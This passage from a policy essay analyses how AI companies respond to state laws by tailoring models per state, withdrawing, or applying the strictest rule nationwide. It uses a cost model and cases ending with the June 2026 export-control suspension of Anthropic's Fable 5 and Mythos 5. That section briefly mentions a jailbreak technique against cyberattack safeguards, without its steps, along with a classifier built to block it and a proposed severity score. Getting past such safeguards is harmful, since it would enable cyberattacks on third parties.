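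A legislature could excuse companies for relying on an approved location service but still hold them strictly liable for what they show to anyone the service places in the state. An investigator on a normal connection in Duluth would then need only one banned picture to prove a violation.

### Which providers a state can hold to its rule

| Provider | Can the state test what users get? | Can it make a penalty stick? |
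|---|---|---|
| Large company that hosts its model and has assets or paying customers in the state | Yes | Usually |
| Small hosted service based elsewhere in the US | Yes | Often, if the company can pay and the case is worth the cost |
| Foreign hosted service with no assets in the country | Yes | Rarely, though a national government may be able to block it |
| Developer of a model that people run on their own machines | No, only the model as published | Mostly not, unless the developer has assets within reach |

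The large hosted providers also serve most people who use AI, so a state that can reach only them can still enforce its rule for most of its residents. But it would miss some of the worst services. A company like xAI has revenue and a reputation to protect, while a nudification site run from abroad may exist only to make fake nudes. Minnesota probably couldn't collect a fine from the site's owners, and would do better to go after the American payment firms and app stores that bring the site customers, if state law allowed it.

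## What providers do: tailor, withdraw, or apply the strictest rule to everyone

A company that a state can find, sue and fine has good reason to obey the state's law, but it can choose how. It can tailor its model for people in that state, withdraw from the state, or follow the state's rule everywhere. Opponents of state AI laws often warn about the last option, because it would let one legislature decide what a chatbot says to people in the other forty-nine states. Research on earlier laws suggests that companies do this less often than opponents fear, and mostly with particular kinds of rules.

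### The California and Brussels effects

The spread of strict rules beyond their borders is known as the California effect, a term from the political scientist David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995). Vogel described companies that had to meet a strict standard in one place and then lobbied for similar rules elsewhere, which other legislatures still had to vote for. People now usually explain the effect with cars. California set tighter emission limits than other states, and carmakers supposedly found it cheaper to build one clean car for the whole country than to build two versions. On this explanation, which Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* points out was not Vogel's, a rule reaches people in other places without a vote by their legislatures.

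Frankenreiter shows why this matters with an invented company that sells widgets in two neighboring jurisdictions. One bans plastic widgets on health grounds, so widgets sold there must be steel. The other allows plastic, and its consumers don't want to pay more for steel. If making both kinds costs too much, the company will sell only steel widgets, and people in the second jurisdiction will pay for a protection that neither they nor their legislature wanted. They would have no such complaint if the company switched because customers everywhere preferred steel.

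The law professor Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can set standards for much of the world without other governments' cooperation, because global companies adopt its rules. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for this:

1. The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
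2. It has institutions with the expertise and power to write and enforce rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while investors can take their money elsewhere.
5. Companies can't divide their production between markets, or don't find it worthwhile.

Bradford thinks the fifth condition explains the most, because it separates cases where a company follows one rule worldwide from cases where it takes advantage of looser rules elsewhere. Sometimes the law makes division impossible. For example, two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe. Sometimes the technology is hard to separate, or two small production runs cost much more than one large one. A company may also want a single global brand, and may not want to tell some customers that it protects them less than it protects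 Europeans.

Minnesota meets some of these conditions. Its consumers won't move to another state to use an image tool, and its legislators voted for a strict rule almost unanimously. But it has less than 2% of the country's people, and providers can easily apply different output rules to a hosted model in different states. Bradford's theory therefore doesn't predict that providers will apply Minnesota's ban nationwide. It would predict wider adoption of a California rule about training data, because California is a much larger market and it is hard to follow a training rule in only one state.

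Companies don't always apply the strictest rule everywhere, even when it comes from a large market. Bradford notes that China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's, but technology companies haven't adopted them worldwide because they don't want customers to associate them with those rules. DeepSeek's R1 did carry Chinese restrictions abroad, but those restrictions were in its parameters, which are the same for everyone who downloads the model.

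### Where the versions split

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies Bradford's theory to the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. In its account, a company first decides whether the European market is still worth serving under the new rules. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for other markets.

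The second decision depends largely on how early in production the two versions have to separate, which Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. If a rule requires different training data, the versions fork early, and the company pays to train, test and maintain both. If the rule only requires a notice on the screen, they fork late, and the second version costs very little. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

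A company also has to consider how the cost of compliance grows with the number of users. A filter is expensive to develop but costs little to run for each additional user, while the cost of human review keeps rising as users are added. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and it would need more if it applied a strict moderation rule to more people. If a state required trained staff to review every conversation about suicide, a chatbot company would have a strong reason to limit the reviews to that state.

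Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices and worker management, would often spread abroad. They expected the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot to spread less, because a company can limit that notice to Europe. They also thought bans were unlikely to spread, since a company can comply by taking the product off the European market. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later changed the draft of the Act, but their reasoning about when companies would make a separate version for Europe still holds.

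They assumed that identifying customers would be cheap, because a good-faith check such as an IP lookup would probably satisfy European law. That is plausible for countries, which these lookups identify correctly more than 99% of the time. Lookups are less accurate for US states, and each mistake may be expensive in a state with strict liability. The cost of telling customers apart could therefore determine whether a provider tailors its model to such a state, withdraws from it, or applies the strictest rule to everyone.

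### Comparing the costs

A company facing a rule in one state can compare its options using five quantities. E is the yearly cost of building and running a local version, F is the penalty for each leak (a forbidden output that reaches someone in the state), and k is the number of leaks the state penalizes in a year. V is the value the company loses among users elsewhere if it applies the rule to them too, and R is the revenue it earns in the state.

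| Response | Main cost per year |
|---|---|
| Tailor | E + F × k |
| Apply the rule to everyone | V |
| Withdraw from the state | R |

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year in the United States, and 1.7% of it, or $17 million, comes from Minnesota. The maximum penalty under the nudification ban is $500,000 per violation. Ignoring engineering costs, 34 leaks penalized at the maximum would wipe out the company's annual earnings in the state, and with any more it would be better off leaving. If the local version costs $2 million a year, 30 leaks would wipe out what remains.

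A company could reach either number quickly. The imaginary filter described earlier let through 59 illegal edits in Minnesota in one day. But the state would have to detect those edits, and a prosecutor might not ask for the maximum. A company that expects the state to prove two or three violations a year would readily tailor its product.

Blocking Minnesota would stop only nine of those 59 illegal edits. The other 50 came from Minnesotans whom the location lookup had placed in other states, so the block would miss them too. The company might persuade a court that it no longer offered the tool in Minnesota, but under strict liability it couldn't count on that. Running its filter on every user in the country would catch most of those 50, and removing the feature for everyone would prevent all 59. Harsh penalties for location errors therefore give a company a reason to change its product nationwide,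 even though the state required a change only within its borders.

Whether the company can afford to do so depends on V. Let s be the state's share of its revenue and v the share of revenue it would lose elsewhere by applying the rule there. Ignoring leaks, a nationwide rule costs less than leaving the state if

v < s ÷ (1 − s)

For Minnesota, s is 1.7%, so following the state's rule everywhere costs less than leaving the state only if the rule drives away less than about 1.7% of revenue in other states. California has about 12% of the country's people. If its share of revenue is similar, the company could lose nearly 14% of its revenue elsewhere before leaving California became cheaper. This calculation puts numbers on Bradford's condition about market size and explains why companies might adopt California's rule everywhere but leave Wyoming over an equally strict one.

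V also varies with the rule. Few people outside Minnesota would cancel a subscription because an image tool refused to make fake nudes of real people. Many adults might object if their chatbot could no longer remember what they told it yesterday, as New York's law for minors requires when a user hasn't passed an age check. They would be more likely to leave if a competitor offered a chatbot with looser rules. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a few large companies can avoid losing users this way if they all adopt the same rule. Google and Facebook, among others, applied a European code on illegal hate speech worldwide.

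Revenue is only a rough measure of what a state is worth to a company. A company that leaves saves the cost of serving users there, but it may also lose national customers with offices in the state.

### What websites did about European privacy law

The best evidence on how companies respond comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to have it erased. It doesn't cover an American company's dealings with Americans, but Google and Facebook announced changes that applied to users everywhere. Many commentators saw this as an example of the Brussels effect.

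Frankenreiter tested whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Half of the American sites rewrote at least a tenth of their policies between April and July 2018, far more than usual. But only 18% changed theirs as much as Google and Facebook had, and more than a third, including Amazon's American site, added nothing.

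He then looked at 67 services with separate policies for American and European users, and found that 33 had added much more new text to the European policy than to the American one. Because a new paragraph may grant a right only to Europeans, he also used a sample of 246 sites whose policies had been checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their data, but by January 2019 users could do so only "in certain jurisdictions".

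Frankenreiter concludes that only a small minority of American services gave Americans the full European protections. In an article for ProMarket, he calls Google's and Facebook's decisions "outliers, not the norm". The comparison of 67 services is a little less persuasive than it looks, because companies that already ran separate sites for Americans and Europeans were probably more prepared than most to treat the two groups differently. The wider sample doesn't have that problem. But a company's practices may differ from its privacy policy.

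In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) recorded how often more than 110,000 websites contacted other companies' servers, for example to show advertisements or track visitors, between May 2017 and November 2018. Websites made fewer of these contacts after the GDPR took effect, even sites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU, which the law didn't cover. The number of contacts soon began to rise again at its earlier rate, but websites' use of other companies' cookies stayed lower until the study ended.

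The two findings are compatible, because a company can limit a promise to one region more easily than a change to its web page. It can offer data erasure only to Europeans by adding a phrase to its policy and checking each request. But if it removes a tracker from its home page, it removes it for every visitor unless it builds a second version of the page. A filter on a hosted model is more like the promise, since the provider can apply it to some requests and not others. A change to training data is more like removing the tracker, because it affects everyone who uses the model unless the provider trains a second one.

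Fear of the law may also have mattered more than the cost of running two versions. Peukert and colleagues explain that companies outside Europe often couldn't tell whether the GDPR applied to them. The maximum fine was €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. Johnson (2024), reviewing the economic research, suggests that foreign companies may have been especially wary of fines based on worldwide revenue. A company that isn't sure where a rule applies might follow it everywhere. State chatbot laws could have the same effect if their geographic reach is unclear.

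Frankenreiter adds that companies may find it easier to apply different rules in different countries than in different US states. If so, his results understate how often one state's rule would spread to other states.

AI companies also write different privacy documents for different places. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers such documents from 11 AI companies in five countries, up to August 2025. OpenAI, for instance, had a separate privacy policy for Europe. New products and regulators' actions prompted most of the changes identified in the study, though companies were often slow to respond to regulators. These documents cover how companies use data and contain little about what their models output.

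### How AI companies have responded

No comparable study exists for rules about a model's behavior, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

| Product | When | What the company did | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | February 2023 | Ended erotic role-play for users everywhere | Users' safety |
| ChatGPT | March and April 2023 | Left Italy for four weeks, then returned with changes | An order from Italy's privacy regulator |
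| Pornhub | Since May 2023 | Left Utah and later many other states | Age checks put users' privacy at risk |
| Apple Intelligence | June 2024 | Delayed its launch in the EU | A European competition law could weaken security |
| Ash | 2025 | Left Illinois | The state's therapy law |
| Character.AI | November 2025 | Ended open-ended chats for minors everywhere | Concerns from regulators and safety experts |
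| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Switched off for everyone | No reliable way to check nationality |
| Grok | August 2026 | Changed its image tools in Minnesota | The state's nudification ban |

A company's stated reason for a change may not be its main one. In early February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' data because it was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people. That same month, users in other countries found that their chatbots had stopped taking part in erotic role-play. The company described this as a safety measure rather than compliance with the order, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the order caused it. The change distressed many users, including people who had come to depend on the product, and in March the company restored the old behavior for those who had signed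 up before February.

OpenAI used all three responses within a month during its dispute with Italy's regulator. When the regulator ordered it to stop using Italians' data at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. In late April, it gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. A few days later, on April 28, ChatGPT returned to Italy with an age check for people there and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI had a reason to limit the age check to Italy, since it would have annoyed users in other countries, whereas many people elsewhere also wanted the setting. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, which Tao and colleagues attribute partly to inadequate disclosure in its privacy policy.

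Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors is the clearest case of a company changing its behavior everywhere. A company that expects many states to adopt similar rules gains little by writing a separate version for each. It also has trouble defending a looser version for children in Ohio after accepting that children in California need protection. Bradford's point about reputation probably applies more strongly to children's safety than to most subjects.

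### Withdrawing from one place

Companies have the strongest reasons to leave when they are small or when a law forbids their whole product. The maker of Ash, a chatbot it sells as a therapist, would have had to turn it into a different product to stay in Illinois under the state's therapy act. The company instead blocked people there and showed them a message urging them to complain to their legislators.

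When Louisiana began requiring age checks in January 2023, Pornhub tailored its service there to comply. The company says its traffic in the state then fell by about 80%, and it still had to pay for the checks. It has an interest in making the checks look harmful, and some of the missing visitors presumably used a VPN or switched to sites that ignored the law. Pornhub has left most of the states that later passed similar laws. Bluesky left Mississippi for a different reason, the cost of building the checks.

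Large companies more often withhold one feature from a big market. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU. It argued that the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to work with competitors' products, could force it to weaken its security. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta used the license for its multimodal Llama models to withhold them from Europeans. Both companies kept offering their other products in Europe, so they lost far less than they would have by leaving.

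Delays like Apple's are also hard to interpret. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company needs time to comply, hopes that disappointed customers will pressure regulators, or both.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

Providers can follow some state laws everywhere with almost no downside for users. The main examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

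SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

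The RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature first passed, described in *Slippery States* (Banham, 2025), required developers to have "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm and to report a safety event within 72 hours. Legislators then agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53, and Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. The act keeps the 72-hour deadline and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

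As with the reminders in chatbot laws, meeting the stricter deadline also meets the looser one. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and the most urgent ones within 24, complies with both states' deadlines. It can also publish one safety plan for both. Because this paperwork doesn't change what users get, V is close to zero, and applying the strictest rules everywhere is the obvious choice.

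SB 53 can still affect the model itself, because it penalizes a developer that doesn't follow its own published plan. If a company promises to test whether every model can help people make biological weapons before releasing it, it has to run those tests on the same model that everyone uses. But the company writes the plan, so it has a lot of control over how much the law affects its work.

Hochul's rewrite is also closer to Vogel's description of the California effect than to the popular version. New York's legislature passed its own law, and the final wording moved toward a standard the largest developers already had to meet.

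### The order to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic faced an order it couldn't follow by geolocation. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and three days later it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order rested on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

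Anthropic cut off every customer that evening, though older Claude models stayed available to everyone. Simon Willison's script got its first error about four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Nationality is much harder to infer than location. A Canadian student in Minneapolis has an American IP address and phone number, and perhaps an American bank card, while an American on holiday in Paris looks like a foreigner. The company would have had to ask its users for passports or similar documents, and some Americans don't have a passport. It had described the withdrawn product as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so even a quick check of each user would have taken a long time in total.

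Business customers added another difficulty. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the order could cover a foreign employee who used one of the models indirectly, through a sales tool or a coding program that sent requests to Anthropic's API. Such requests don't show the user's nationality or location. Under the "deemed exports" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

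The company couldn't tailor access that evening because it couldn't build a nationality check in a few hours. It also couldn't apply a milder form of the rule to everyone, since the rule was about who could use the models. Its remaining options were to switch the models off or defy a national security order, and export-control violations can bring criminal penalties.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was necessary. The government worried that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws without it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that view, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. Some outside critics thought the company had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*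 (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. But Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish".

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Following a list of approved customers is far easier than checking each user's nationality, because a provider already knows which organization holds each account. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day, 19 days after the order.

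Anthropic had made several changes by then. It had trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique, and it had promised the government:

- early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release;
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research on security;
- help in developing a common safety standard for the industry.

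It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score how dangerous a jailbreak is. The proposed score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. MeriTalk reports that the department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government.

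None of these changes allowed Anthropic to tell foreigners from Americans. Access returned because the government dropped its demand to restrict some users and accepted stronger safeguards for everyone instead. Those safeguards also caused more false alarms on ordinary coding work.

### What compliance costs

Companies and their advisers often say that when laws differ from place to place, they have to follow the strictest one. Timothy Shields, a lawyer who advises businesses on data privacy and technology, told Banham that state AI laws compel "many companies to grudgingly accommodate the rules of the most restrictive state", but the two examples he gave show companies tailoring or withdrawing their products instead. A health care company wrote state-specific versions of its recruiting software, and an insurer abandoned an AI tool that had broken three states' rules. Shields couldn't name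 either client or give any costs.

Most of the published estimates come from organizations that stand to gain from a high figure, and none measures the cost of changing a chatbot's behavior in one state.

| Estimate | What it covers | Source's interest |
|---|---|---|
| $122 billion a year | A US privacy law modeled on Europe's or California's | A think tank that wanted Congress to override state privacy laws |
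| $1 million to $10 million per company | What 68% of US companies expected to spend on the GDPR | A consulting firm that sells help with compliance |
| Up to 17% of investment | High-risk AI systems under the draft AI Act | Researchers on AI policy, with no obvious stake |

The largest cost estimate, from ITIF's *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019), works out at roughly $370 per American per year. It covers one strict national law, so it is weak evidence of the extra cost of having different laws in different states. If anything, it is a reason to tailor, because tailoring keeps a strict state's rule from spreading to other states.

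The GDPR figures come from a PwC survey cited in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation*. Another 9% of the companies expected to spend more than $10 million. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. Kalshi's first geofence for Nevada, though poor, cost a small fraction of what the company had told a court to expect.

Siegmann and Anderljung's 17% is an upper limit on the cost of compliance for systems the draft act treated as high-risk, a group that mostly excluded ordinary chatbots. It covers the cost of meeting the rules, whether a company does so only in Europe or everywhere.

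Small companies have more reason to complain than these totals suggest. A lawyer's review of a new state law costs about the same for a company with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Sezaneh Seymour of the insurer Coalition told Banham that smaller firms often can't hire compliance teams the way large corporations can. Coalition sells insurance against this kind of risk, so it has an interest in the claim, but Bluesky's departure from Mississippi supports it.

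### Which response is most common

Nobody has counted how often AI companies choose each response, but tailoring is probably more common than news reports and the list of known cases suggest. When a company leaves a state, it usually announces the decision, and its users notice at once. But a company has no reason to tell anyone that it has added a paragraph to its model's instructions for people in New York, and users in other states see no difference.

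Large companies will probably tailor their hosted models in most cases where the forbidden output is easy to separate from the rest of the product and users elsewhere would miss it. The GDPR studies support this, though their evidence comes from comparing countries. Companies are more likely to apply a rule everywhere when it barely affects users, as with reminders and safety reports, or when it protects children and other states seem about to adopt it. They are also more likely to do so when the rule applies to training.

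A company is most likely to withdraw from a single state when it is small, when the state brings in little revenue, or when the law forbids its main product. Companies rarely switch a product off for everyone. Anthropic did so when it had a few hours to comply with an order, faced severe penalties and couldn't tell which users the order covered.
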